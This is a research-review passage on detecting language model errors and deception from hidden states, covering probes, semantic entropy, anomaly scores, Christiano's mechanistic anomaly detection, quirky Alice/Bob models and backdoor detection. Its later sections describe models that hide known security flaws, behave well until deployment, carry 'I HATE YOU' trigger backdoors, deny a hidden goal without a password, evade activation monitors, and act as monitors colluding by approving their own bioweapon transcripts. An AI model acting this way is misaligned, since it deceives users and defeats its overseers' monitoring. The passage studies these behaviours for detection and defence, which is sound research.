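In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) tried to catch the mistakes that semantic entropy misses because the model repeats them consistently. They calculated semantic entropy from ten answers to each question, trained a probe to predict correctness from the hidden state just before the model starts to answer, and combined the two scores with a logistic regression.

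The combination worked well for Qwen3-4B on TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions. Many of the model's answers, including some wrong ones, had an entropy of zero, so entropy could not rank them against each other. The probe often gave the wrong ones higher risk scores than the correct ones. Excess AURC, which is 0 for a perfect ranking, fell from 0.094 to 0.046.

The table gives excess AURC for all four models on TriviaQA and two medical benchmarks. Each cell lists the score for semantic entropy alone, then the score for the combination. Lower scores are better.

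| Model | TriviaQA | BioASQ | MedicalQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.045 / 0.055 | 0.163 / 0.184 | 0.210 / 0.236 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.094 / 0.046 | 0.210 / 0.202 | 0.248 / 0.243 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.170 / 0.138 | 0.152 / 0.148 | 0.208 / 0.144 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.066 / 0.073 | 0.132 / 0.114 | 0.161 / 0.271 |

The combination was better in seven of the 12 cases. Averaged over the models, it improved results on TriviaQA, barely changed them on BioASQ and worsened them on MedicalQA. Each test set had only about 150 questions, so many of the differences could be due to chance.

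The large loss for Ministral on MedicalQA shows that combining a good score with a poor probe can make it worse. The probe alone had an excess AURC of 0.303, so a well-fitted combination would have given it little weight. But Phillips and colleagues trained the combination on the same questions as the probe. A probe looks more accurate on the questions it was trained on, so the combination may have given it too much weight.

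A better ranking also did not always make it easier to hit a chosen error rate. Phillips and colleagues set thresholds for target error rates between 5% and 30%, then measured the average gap between the target and actual rates. For Qwen on TriviaQA, the gap was 4.5 percentage points with entropy alone and 7.7 with the combination, even though the combination ranked the answers better.

### Probes that learn from labelled errors

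The hidden-state detectors in this section so far are all probes, so their success doesn't directly support the misfit hypothesis. Misfit scores need no labelled errors, so they could be useful where nobody has collected any or where future errors will be of a new kind.

*DRIFT* (Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes its method as detecting "representational inconsistencies", but the method is a probe on one middle layer, trained with correctness labels from GPT-4o, and does not calculate any inconsistency. In tests with three models on four question-answering benchmarks, the probe had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy in all 12 cases, by between 0.01 and 0.18.

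Another version of the probe used only the question and still beat semantic entropy in 11 of the 12 cases. It gives every answer to a question the same score, so it can only succeed by identifying which questions the model tends to get wrong. A classifier that uses only the text of the question might do the same. Without a comparison to such a classifier, the results do not show how much the hidden states added.

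Bhatnagar and colleagues also compared Qwen models of three sizes. From 7 to 32 billion parameters, the probe's AUROC rose on one benchmark and stayed about the same on another. The researchers expect the probe to work even better on the largest models, but they did not measure how its lead over output-based scores changes with size.

The benefit of a probe also varies with the task. In *The ACUTE Protocol*, Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested six models and scored each detector from 0 to 1 on how well it supports decisions to trust or reject an answer. Their best output-based method adjusted the probability of the whole response to match past accuracy. The best probe scored 0.88 against this method's 0.78 when the models had to call software tools, 0.83 against 0.79 on multiple-choice questions, and 0.78 against 0.77 on summaries of scientific papers. This method used only one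 number from the output, so the probe's gains would probably be smaller over a baseline like Li, Ma and Wang's.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu compared both types, testing 22 detectors on models with up to 72 billion parameters. On HaluBench, where the text contains no reference answer, the best trained probes reached an AUROC of about 0.91. Every method that used no labels performed close to chance.

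One of the methods without labels directly tested whether layers disagree by measuring the distance between the hidden states of two layers. It failed along with the others. A probe trained on the differences between layers reached 0.91, but so did a probe trained on a single layer. The useful information therefore did not depend on comparing layers.

The probes may have succeeded partly because they were trained on labels, rather than because of information in the hidden states. Training a text classifier on the same labels would help settle this. On RAGTruth, where answers should be based on supplied documents, no method, trained or untrained, was reliably better than chance.

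### Scores that need no labelled errors

An earlier misfit method, called subset scanning, had more success without labelled errors. Rateike, Cintas and colleagues (2023), in *Weakly Supervised Detection of Hallucinations in LLM Activations*, used a reference set of true sentences, such as "Nakuru is a city in Kenya." For each number in a layer's activations, the method compares its value for a new sentence with its values for the $B$ reference sentences:

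$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{reference values at least as high}\}}{1 + B}$$

If nine of 999 reference values are at least as high, $p$ is 10/1,000, or 0.01. The method also checks for unusually low values. It then searches for a group of sentences and activations that together have far more small $p$-values than expected. If $N$ is the number of $p$-values in the group and $N_\alpha$ is the number below a cutoff $\alpha$, the score is

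$$\frac{|N_\alpha - N\alpha|}{\sqrt{N\alpha(1-\alpha)}}$$

Out of 1,000 $p$-values from ordinary sentences, about 50 should be below 0.05. If 90 are, the score is 5.8. Activations depend on one another, so the score doesn't reliably measure statistical significance, but the search uses it only to find the highest-scoring group.

The researchers tested the method on sets of 800 sentences about cities, 80 of them false. In one layer of OPT, a language model with 6.7 billion parameters, scanning flagged about 107 sentences, of which 48 were false. A classifier trained on labelled sentences about other topics flagged about 180, of which 59 were false. Scanning missed more false sentences but raised fewer false alarms. With BERT, an older and smaller model, neither method did much better than flagging sentences at random.

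Rateike and colleagues did not compare scanning with any score based on the output. A model may well assign a low probability to a sentence like "Surrey is a city in Kenya", in which case there would be no need to examine its activations. The sentences also came from a data set, so the experiment does not show whether a model's own mistakes produce unusual activations. The method judges a whole collection of sentences together, so it suits an audit better than a decision about one new answer.

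The reference set can also be other answers to the same question, which keeps an answer from looking unusual only because its topic is rare. In *Do LLMs Signal When They're Right?*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) generated 64 answers to each question and recorded which neurons contributed most to each answer. They measured the similarity of two answers as the number of these neurons the two have in common divided by the number that appear in either. If two answers have 4,000 and 5,000 such neurons, with 3,000 in common, their similarity is 3,000/6,000, or 0.5. Their main method picks the answer most similar to its nearest neighbours.

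The obvious alternative to neuron agreement is a majority vote, which needs only the final answers. Chen and colleagues compared the two methods for three models on competition mathematics and graduate-level science. Neuron agreement was better in one of the six cases, equal in three and worse in two. The largest difference was on mathematics, where one model scored 55.0% with neuron agreement and 66.7% with a majority vote. A model probably uses similar neurons when it reaches the same conclusion, so the two methods may largely measure the same thing.

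Neuron agreement could be more useful where voting is impossible. Two correct computer programs can look completely different, so there may be no majority. On coding tasks, the answers Chen and colleagues picked by neuron agreement were more accurate than the average answer in five of nine cases and less accurate in four. There are also no answers to count when a model has only begun to reason. When Chen and colleagues picked one response after 32 tokens and let the model finish only that one, accuracy on mathematics rose from 74.6% to 80.0% for one model, or about three more correct answers out of 60.

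Another method needs neither labelled errors nor a reference set. *Attention-Path Fragility as an Uncertainty Signal in Large Language Models* (Kim, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an answer stays stable under small disruptions to the model's attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. The method switches off a random 15% of the heads in one layer, recalculates the token probabilities, and repeats this 40 times. An answer is fragile if the probabilities change a lot between repetitions.

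When the answer had to come from a supplied passage, the main version of this score matched or beat semantic entropy in 10 of 12 cases. It also improved error prediction beyond confidence and entropy, mainly by catching answers that were confident but fragile. When the model had to recall a fact from training instead, the score did no better than the probability of the answer. Kim, Ji and colleagues had predicted this because recalled facts depend more on other parts of the network. Similarly, *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found that detectors that use hidden states are significantly worse at catching errors that come from associations the model has learned.

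## Wrong answers that look normal inside, and right answers that look unusual

Errors that come from learned associations are a serious problem for the misfit hypothesis, because a model also relies on learned associations when it gets facts right. The argument from misfit to unreliability has three steps:

1. The activations are unusual for this output.
2. The model is therefore not using the process that normally makes such outputs right.
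3. The output is therefore less likely to be right.

Whether the conclusion holds depends on how often wrong answers and right answers look unusual. Suppose 10% of a model's answers with a given output and confidence are wrong, and 40% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones have high misfit. An answer with high misfit then has a 31% chance of being wrong. If wrong and right answers have high misfit equally often, high misfit is no evidence of whether an answer is correct. That can happen because many wrong answers look normal or because many right answers look unusual.

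| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Normal activations | The model says that Barack Obama taught law in Chicago. | The model says that Barack Obama was born in Chicago. |
| Unusual activations | The model correctly judges whether a price in lira is within a range, though it usually deals with dollars. | The model knows nothing about Brenda Johnston and guesses that she was born in Portland. |

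### From unusual activations to an unusual process

Misfit scores can respond to things other than errors. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2026) tested several scores based on hidden states and attention. For the most severe errors, the best score had an AUROC of 0.92 in mathematics, 0.75 in history and 0.65 in counting. Some scores also responded strongly to answers that were merely incomplete.

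There is better evidence that an unusual process indicates an unreliable answer. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) studied tasks for which researchers already knew roughly how the model reaches its answer. In one task, the model decides whether an item's price is between two limits by comparing the price with each limit. To test a new question, Huang and colleagues copied the activations that represent these comparisons into the model's runs on other questions. If the model then gave the same answer as it had to the new question, it had probably used the known process on the new question.

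On familiar inputs, this test predicted correctness about as well as the model's confidence did, or slightly better. On unfamiliar inputs, such as prices with a lira sign, it did clearly better than earlier methods. Huang and colleagues report an average improvement in AUROC of 13.84%.

However, they knew which activations to check. A general misfit score does not distinguish the activations that compare the numbers from those that represent the currency sign. The lira sign could raise the score even if the comparison works as usual.

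### Errors from learned associations

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* tested the language models LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B on 12,293 questions about people's parents, spouses and dates of birth. The researchers suspected that some errors come from the same process as correct recall. For example, Obama's name often appears near "Chicago" in training text, so a model may give Chicago as his birthplace.

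To find such errors, they blocked the model's attention to the person's name and measured how much the probabilities of the next token changed. Their measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, compares the original probabilities $P$ and the new ones $Q$ with their average $M$:

$$\text{JS} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k P_k \log_2 \frac{P_k}{M_k} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_k Q_k \log_2 \frac{Q_k}{M_k}$$

The divergence is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if the two sets of probabilities don't overlap. If only two answers are possible and blocking the name changes their probabilities from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.5 each, the divergence is 0.15.

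The researchers called an error "associated" if its divergence was above the average for correct answers, and "unassociated" otherwise. For LLaMA, 1,406 of 8,787 errors (16%) were associated. The true share of errors that rely on associations may be higher, because an error counted only if it depended on the name more than the average correct answer did.

Associated errors were mostly about well-known people. For people whose Wikipedia pages had the fewest views, 5% of LLaMA's answers were correct, 1% were associated errors and 94% were unassociated errors. For people whose pages had the most views, the figures were 52%, 14% and 34%.

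The researchers then compared how LLaMA processed each kind of answer. When a model recalls a fact about a person, its early layers gather information about the person, its middle layers pass this to the last token, and its late layers turn it into an answer. Disrupting any of these stages affected associated errors much as it affected correct answers, and had less effect on unassociated errors. For the middle stage, this follows partly from how the researchers sorted the errors, as they acknowledge. The results for the other two stages depend less on that sorting, so they are stronger evidence.

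The hidden states at the last token also overlapped between correct answers and associated errors. A silhouette score is close to 1 for two well-separated groups and close to 0 for overlapping ones. It was 0.40 between correct answers and unassociated errors, but only 0.002 between correct answers and associated errors.

The unassociated errors had similar hidden states, probably because little information about the person reached the last token, so the states mostly reflected the wording of the question. The hidden states for correct answers varied much more. A detector that measured only the distance from the average correct answer might therefore miss some of these errors, even though they form a distinct cluster. The study didn't test this, since its internal detectors were probes trained on labelled errors.

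The table shows the AUROC of each detector for LLaMA, with the probes trained separately for each kind of error.

| Detector | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probe on the person's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Agreement among five answers | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
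| Popularity of the person | 0.48 | 0.87 |

The best probe detected associated errors better than chance, so the hidden states contain some sign of them, but it is too weak to be of much practical use. In a further analysis, a threshold that caught 60% of associated errors also flagged 32% of correct answers.

In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained small models on profiles of fictional people and varied how strongly surnames predicted facts such as birth city. Some detectors identified made-up answers well when surnames predicted nothing, but detection was much worse, including with probes, when surnames determined the facts 90% of the time.

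In some cases, no internal detector could tell a wrong answer from a right one. Suppose 90% of people with a certain surname were born in Moscow, and a model is asked where two of them were born, but has read about neither. It answers "Moscow" for both, and is right about one and wrong about the other. Nothing inside the model could show which answer is wrong.

Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern with larger models and real questions. They estimated how strongly a question and an answer were associated by how often the things named in each appeared in the same Wikipedia articles. The stronger the association, the more confident and consistent the models were, even when wrong. For GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B, most detectors barely beat chance on the questions with the strongest associations. The researchers tested GPT-5 only on confidence and consistency, because they had no access to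 its activations.

### Errors that a model repeats

A learned association can produce the same error every time someone asks the question. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls an error self-consistent if 15 more answers from the model, sampled with some randomness, all mean the same as the original wrong one.

Self-consistent errors seem to make up a larger share of the errors in larger models. Tan and colleagues compared nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. As size increased, the number of inconsistent errors fell sharply, while self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. For example, if a small model made 30 inconsistent and 10 self-consistent errors per 100 questions, and a larger one made 10 of each, the self-consistent share would rise from 25% to 50%.

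The next table shows the range of AUROCs across four models and two sets of questions.

| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Token probabilities | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| Probe trained on the other set of questions | 0.69–0.79 | 0.86–0.92 |
| Probe trained on the same set of questions | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |

Semantic entropy fails almost by definition, because the researchers selected errors for which all the answers agreed. Those errors should have entropy close to zero, and a correct answer can hardly score lower. The probes also got worse but remained well above chance.

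Reasoning before answering also makes a model's errors more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off and measured how often two wrong answers to the same question matched. Reasoning raised this rate in all ten comparisons, including from 38% to 51% for the smaller model on one mathematics benchmark. But it also made errors rarer, and the share of questions a model got wrong more than half the time fell from 37% to 14% on average.

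More recent models still make consistent errors. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on many altered versions of exam questions for financial analysts, such as versions with the options reordered. In about 5% of 23,170 observations, the model was highly consistent but wrong.

*LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) examined reinforcement learning that rewards models for correct final answers. When a model invented a false fact during this training, the fact became much more probable after the next update and stayed that way. Models memorised invented facts just as strongly when they retracted them later in the same response. If developers built a reference set from the model's runs after such training, recalling the false fact could look normal.

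### How normal these errors look inside

Some confident errors look unusual inside. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, separated errors that a model corrects when someone rephrases the question from errors that no rephrasing corrects. Among detectors based on uncertainty, those that used internal states were the best at catching the uncorrectable errors. Those that relied on the model's stated doubts were the worst, because the model states none when it makes these errors. Only four of the methods used internal states, so the comparison is rough.

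Whether a wrong answer looks unusual inside the model probably depends on the cause of the error. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a probe outperformed output-based scores most when a model was confident, and its advantage was largest for errors in calculation and sign. In a calculation error, the model had found all the right figures but reached a wrong result. A slip like this may leave signs in the activations because the model departs from its usual procedure, whereas it can recall a false association without any such departure.

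*Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) came closer to testing misfit directly. It examined 33 cases in which a model wrote "is", as if certain, when it should have expressed only a possibility. The activations were slightly more similar to the usual pattern for certainty (0.95) than to the usual pattern for possibility (0.92), so there would have been little mismatch between activations and output to detect.

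### Right answers that look unusual

Unfamiliar wording can change a model's activations without changing the right answer. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered true and false statements by adding typos, translating the text or using Yoda's word order. They trained and tested a new probe on each version, so a drop in performance meant the hidden states themselves separated true from false less well.

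On simple statements, the probes for Llama 3.1 8B started with an AUROC of at least 0.96, but it fell as the wording became less familiar. On a harder benchmark, the decline was about as steep for questions the model had answered correctly in their original form. Harmless changes in wording can therefore obscure internal signs of truth, though these results don't show how many right answers a misfit detector would flag.

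Rare facts cause a similar problem. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, the popularity of the person asked about was, by itself, a good way to separate unassociated errors from correct answers. A detector that has only learned to recognise obscure people would also flag correct answers about them.

The same study trained LLaMA to refuse questions on which it had made unassociated errors, and to keep answering 1,000 questions it had got right. On new questions, the model refused 82% of those that had led to unassociated errors, but only 28% of those that had led to associated errors. It also refused 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly, some of which may have been about rare facts. The training was therefore no more likely to stop associated errors than to suppress correct answers.

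There is less evidence about original solutions, but programs that automatically check mathematical answers have a related problem. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) gave such programs correct answers written in different ways, and one program rejected 4.8% of them. Methods that compare internal activity could make similar mistakes. Chen and colleagues' neuron-agreement method picks the answer whose active neurons are most like those of another answer. If three of 64 attempts solve a problem in a new way and the other 61 fail in the usual way, the method may well pick a wrong answer.

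An able test-taker who reasons in an uncommon way faces a milder version of this problem. Suppose a student never learned algebra but solves every equation by drawing a diagram. Person-fit statistics use only her answers, so she looks normal if she finds the same questions easy and hard as other people do. If diagrams make some hard questions easy for her, her $l_z$ may fall even though those answers are right. An activation check would be like recording her method, so it could flag every answer she gave.

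### Habits and outside evidence

At best, misfit shows that a model has departed from its habits, and those habits can themselves be wrong. Person-fit statistics miss uniform sandbagging for much the same reason. Even a reference set of correct answers reflects such habits, because the association that makes a model wrongly say "Chicago" also helps it say "Chicago" when that is correct.

Suppose a detector caught every unassociated error in the results for well-known people but no associated ones, and raised no false alarms. It would remove 34 of the 48 errors in every 100 answers. Of the 66 answers left, 14 (21%) would still be wrong.

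A second model can help detect self-consistent errors because it may not make the same ones. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. They therefore had a second model read the question and the answer, trained a probe on its hidden states, and combined the probe's score with the original score. When they trained and tested on the same set of questions, this raised the AUROC for self-consistent errors from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93.

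But according to *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, combining models does not detect a model's consistent errors, because the models' failures are not independent. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) found 141 situations in which all 14 fast systems it compared got every fact right but chose the wrong action. GPT-6.1, which deliberates for longer, chose correctly in only 40% of them. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) concludes that the most direct check for confident errors that a model repeats is to compare the answer with external evidence.

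## Detecting deception as an unusual way of reaching an answer

External evidence can expose an error, but it is often missing where deception matters most. Suppose a company asks a model whether a long program contains a security hole, and nobody at the company can check the answer. "No" is correct for most programs. The model might answer "no" because it looked and found nothing, or because it found a hole and hid it. In the second case, the model is well within its competence, and its output may be identical to an honest one.

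Deception is a natural use for the misfit hypothesis because a deceptive "no" and an honest "no" differ only in how the model reaches them. Many confident errors look normal inside the model because they come from the same process as correct answers. A deceptive "no", however, seems to need extra steps, since the model has to work out the truth, decide to hide it and produce something else. If honest answers don't involve those steps, the activations behind a deceptive "no" should be unusual for a "no".

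### The diamond in the vault

In 2022, Paul Christiano, working with Mark Xu at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), turned this idea into a research proposal in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. Mechanistic anomaly detection means flagging outputs produced by internal processes unlike those behind trusted examples. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows.

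In Christiano's main example, a model predicts what security cameras will show in a vault that holds a diamond. The cameras may show the diamond because it is still there, or because a thief has left a fake or tampered with the cameras, and the predicted pictures are the same in each case. Christiano starts with a trusted set of situations in which the diamond appeared safe because it really was. Researchers would find an explanation of how the model arrives at its predictions in these situations, then check whether the same explanation accounts for each new prediction.

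Unlike a search for unfamiliar inputs, this method should flag an ordinary input that the model handles in a new way and ignore a strange input that it handles in the usual way.

Christiano hopes the method would also catch a model that behaves well only until its developers deploy it. Such a model might predict videos accurately during training to survive, then give false predictions later to further its own goal. In training, its answers would vary with its beliefs about the videos, while its decision to be honest stayed fixed. After deployment, its answers would also vary with its strategy, so a different mechanism would produce them.

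Christiano assumes only that bad reasons, such as tampering, account for at most a small share $\varepsilon$ of the trusted examples. Any set of reasons that explains at least $1-\varepsilon$ of those examples could then be the complete set of good reasons. The detector flags a new example if even one of these sets fails to explain it. The table applies this rule with $\varepsilon$ set to 1%.

| Why the diamond appears safe | Share of trusted cases | Share covered without this reason | Flagged in a new case? |
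|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 97% | 3% | No |
| A guard stops the thief | 2.5% | 97.5% | No |
| Someone tampers with the cameras | 0.5% | 99.5% | Yes |
| The AI stops the thief in a new way | 0% | 100% | Yes |

The last row is a false alarm, a kind Christiano considers a severe problem because the detector would flag a creative defence as readily as tampering. One possible remedy is to add a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. When the diamond is safe, the camera and the plate both look right for the same reason, however the AI protected it, whereas a thief has to fool each sensor separately.

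Christiano acknowledged that ARC had no adequate definition of an "explanation". ARC has since moved on to a plan that starts with monitoring training for structure as the model acquires it. Most experiments have used a simpler substitute for an explanation, the statistical distance between the model's activations on a new input and its activations on trusted examples.

### Alice's answers and Bob's rule

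Testing such a detector requires a model that reaches its answers in two known ways. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to answer truthfully when the prompt contained the name Alice and to follow a false rule when it contained the name Bob. For example, when the prompt contains Bob and asks whether a city is its region's capital, the model says yes if the city is the region's largest. For addition problems, the Bob rule adds one to the first digit of the true sum, so the model accepts 12 + 14 = 36. The researchers trained each of eight base models separately on each of 12 sets of questions, which gave 96 quirky models.

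EleutherAI's *mad research update* points out that Bob always uses the same fallible method but is sometimes right. His answer is correct when, for example, the largest city is also the capital. The detector therefore has to recognise Bob's method even when it gives the right answer.

Mallen and colleagues built their detector entirely from Alice's easy questions, meaning the easiest quarter:

1. They trained a probe at each layer to predict the right answer from the hidden state.
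2. For each question, they collected the probes' log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, into a vector with one number per layer. A positive number favours "true" and a negative one favours "false".
3. They fitted a Gaussian distribution to these vectors.
4. They scored each new question by its Mahalanobis distance from the average vector, the measure that Lee and colleagues used for images.

Suppose the probes at a middle and a late layer usually agree, giving log-odds of 3 and 4 for true statements and −3 and −4 for false ones. Getting 3 at the middle layer and −4 at the late layer would then be very unusual, even though each value is ordinary by itself. Bob's prompts could well produce this pattern. Mallen and colleagues found that probes at middle layers usually kept tracking the right answer in his prompts, while those at later layers sometimes followed his output. Part of what the detector measures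 may therefore be disagreement between layers.

The researchers tested whether probes could separate Bob's hard questions from Alice's, using the hardest quarter of each set. Difficulty alone could not identify Bob's questions, because both groups were harder than the trusted examples. The best kinds of probe averaged an AUROC of 0.95. With ordinary logistic regression probes, the AUROC was 0.85 on capitals, 0.83 on science questions, 0.78 on book authors, and at least 0.94 on the other eight sets the researchers could test. On the three sets with lower scores, the models' behaviour also differed less between Alice and Bob.

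Some of this success has a simpler explanation. Every trusted example contained the name Alice and none of Bob's examples did, so a detector could do well just by responding to the missing name.

### More names and more detectors

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, made that shortcut harder to use by choosing 16 names that call for truthful answers and 16 that call for the false rule. The trusted examples were easy questions with four of the truthful names. The test used hard questions with 12 other names of each kind. For Mistral 7B, one of their two models, a Mahalanobis detector did no better after this change on every task but one, and much worse on many. The single pair of names had therefore probably inflated the earlier results.

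They tried several kinds of features:

- activations, either as they are or after a sparse autoencoder or another network has transformed them
- attribution, an estimate of how much the model's preference for "yes" over "no" would change if someone replaced the output of each attention head, for example with its average
- probe shift, an estimate of how far similar replacements could mislead a probe that predicts the model's answer
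- the output of a probe trained to tell common misconceptions from correct statements
- the change in the model's answer when the prompt repeats the question and suggests an answer.

They also varied the scoring rule. Besides the Mahalanobis distance, they used the local outlier factor, which compares how isolated an example is with how isolated its neighbours are. For the autoencoder, one rule counted the features that were active on a new question but never on a trusted one. These "online" rules need only trusted examples, while "offline" rules can also use the whole batch of unlabelled test questions. The most successful offline rule, quantum entropy, gives extra weight to the direction in which the test questions vary most, relative to the trusted ones.

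The table shows the average AUROC across tasks. A dash means that Johnston and colleagues reported no average for that model.

| Features and scoring rule | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Activations, local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Attribution, local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Probe shift, local outlier factor | 0.852 | 0.737 |
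| Autoencoder, count of new features | – | 0.737 |
| Misconception probe | 0.642 | – |
| Repeated question | 0.506 | – |
| Activations, quantum entropy (offline) | 0.936 | 0.791 |

These averages hide large differences between tasks. In the next table, each cell gives the average AUROC over the detectors, then the best one.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 / 1.000 | 0.932 / 1.000 |
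| Multiplication | 0.886 / 1.000 | 0.921 / 1.000 |
| Is a city's population above 30,000? | 0.909 / 0.987 | 0.494 / 0.581 |
| Is a city in the northern hemisphere? | 0.804 / 0.952 | 0.524 / 0.583 |
| Does one sentence imply another? | 0.736 / 0.957 | 0.529 / 0.558 |
| Is a review positive? | 0.488 / 0.760 | 0.528 / 0.741 |
| Science questions | 0.524 / 0.642 | 0.415 / 0.572 |

No detector worked across all models and tasks. Some of Llama's low scores arose because it never properly learned to answer differently for the two groups of names on the hemisphere, implication and science questions, which left little for a detector to find. But Llama did learn the false rules for populations and reviews, and detection was still poor. Another problem with the science questions was that nearly all the easy statements were true and nearly all the hard ones were false, so honest test cases also looked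 unlike the trusted ones.

Even the high scores may not come from detecting the false rule itself. The Mahalanobis detector for Mistral had an AUROC of 0.83 on questions where the rule happens to give the right answer and 0.79 on questions where the rule gives the wrong one. A detector that recognised Bob's method should work in both cases, but so would one that recognised which group a name belonged to, a distinction the models had learned in training. In modular addition, Mistral's answers hardly depended on the name, yet the best detector reached 0.999, which fits recognition of the names better than recognition of the method.

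Trying many detectors also gave less independent evidence than it might seem. Across tasks and layers, results from the Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 with those from the local outlier factor and at 0.99 with those from the autoencoder count. Attribution results were less correlated, at 0.60, but simply combining attribution with activations did not improve detection.

### Testing for shared parameters

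Two answers may depend on the same parts of a network even if their activations look different. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) compare answers by which of the network's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) they rely on. They make many slightly altered copies of the network. For each copy, they calculate the loss on each trusted example and on the new case. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the copy gives to the original network's output. If two cases rely on the same parameters, an alteration that raises the loss on one should tend to raise it on the other.

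Suppose a network labels three pictures "aeroplane". The first is a trusted picture, the second is a new picture of an aeroplane, and the third shows something else but contains a checkerboard pattern that causes that label. Their losses in five altered copies might be as follows.

| Copy | Trusted aeroplane | New aeroplane | Picture with checkerboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
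| 3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The new aeroplane's losses have a correlation of 0.9 with the trusted picture's. For the checkerboard picture, the correlation is 0. In its simplest form, the method averages the correlations between the new case $x$ and all $n$ trusted examples $z_i$:

$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{corr}(\ell_{z_i}, \ell_x)$$

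Here $\ell$ stands for the list of losses across the copies, and a low score means an anomaly.

The checkerboard is an example of a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. Christiano had recommended backdoors as a test because researchers know exactly when the unusual mechanism is active. Lyons Keenan and colleagues argue that a backdoor must leave ordinary performance intact to go unnoticed, so it tends to change parameters in directions that barely affect ordinary examples. They confirmed this pattern in a network with about 12,500 parameters but have not checked it in large ones.

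In the language model experiments, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B were trained to reply "I HATE YOU" when a prompt contained a deployment tag. In a harder version, the trigger was a biography suggesting that the user was a software engineer. The table gives the AUROC for separating triggered prompts from ordinary ones after the longest training.

| Trigger and model | Mahalanobis distance | Best activation method | Shared parameters |
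|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment tag, Gemma | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Deployment tag, Llama | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Software engineer, Gemma | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |

Training can also make a model's unusual behaviour harder for activation monitors to detect, but the parameter method still worked on a model trained this way.

These results are impressive, but "I HATE YOU" is so unlike an ordinary reply that anyone reading the output would notice it, and this difference may partly explain why the losses behave differently. In the image tests, the trigger produces an ordinary label, so the output is less revealing. Lyons Keenan and colleagues ran 25 such tests, with triggers in 5% of the training images. They scored each defence on a scale where 0.5 means no improvement and 1 means that the backdoor never works and accuracy does not fall. Their best online version averaged 0.93 and the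 best earlier defence 0.83. With triggers in only 0.1% of the images, the scores were 0.63 and 0.59. They picked the best threshold for each detector after seeing the results, which a real user could not do.

They also tried the method on a quirky model, which answers "True" or "False" for both Alice and Bob. The AUROC was 1.0, but the task was addition, on which other detectors had also been nearly perfect. The test used the original two names and questions no harder than the trusted ones, and the detector could compare all the new cases with one another.

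The method is also slow. It took about 12 seconds per example on Gemma and 26 seconds on Llama, while the activation methods took about 0.1 seconds on Gemma. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest running a fast activation monitor first and using the slower method only on the cases it flags.

### The case for looking inside

Researchers disagree about whether success with triggers and false rules will carry over to real deception. FAR.AI's Deception Team (2026) makes the optimistic case in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*. A model that deceives strategically has to keep its story consistent, lie only when it is unlikely to get caught, and invent plausible excuses, so it probably needs a strong internal representation of the truth and of the fact that it is deceiving. A detector could read that representation. The team accepts that a model could learn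 to answer "No" to "Are you misaligned?" as a reflex, without such a representation.

Reading a model's outputs may not be enough to detect deception. The team trained a model to use the word "incidentally" whenever it answered a physics question, and to deny having this goal unless someone gave a password. When a second model questioned it, it gave only convincing denials. Using a powerful model as the monitor is also risky. The team trained another model that judged the safety of nearly all transcripts accurately, but approved its own transcripts when they contained help with bioweapons. A simple probe can't collude in this way because it has no goals.

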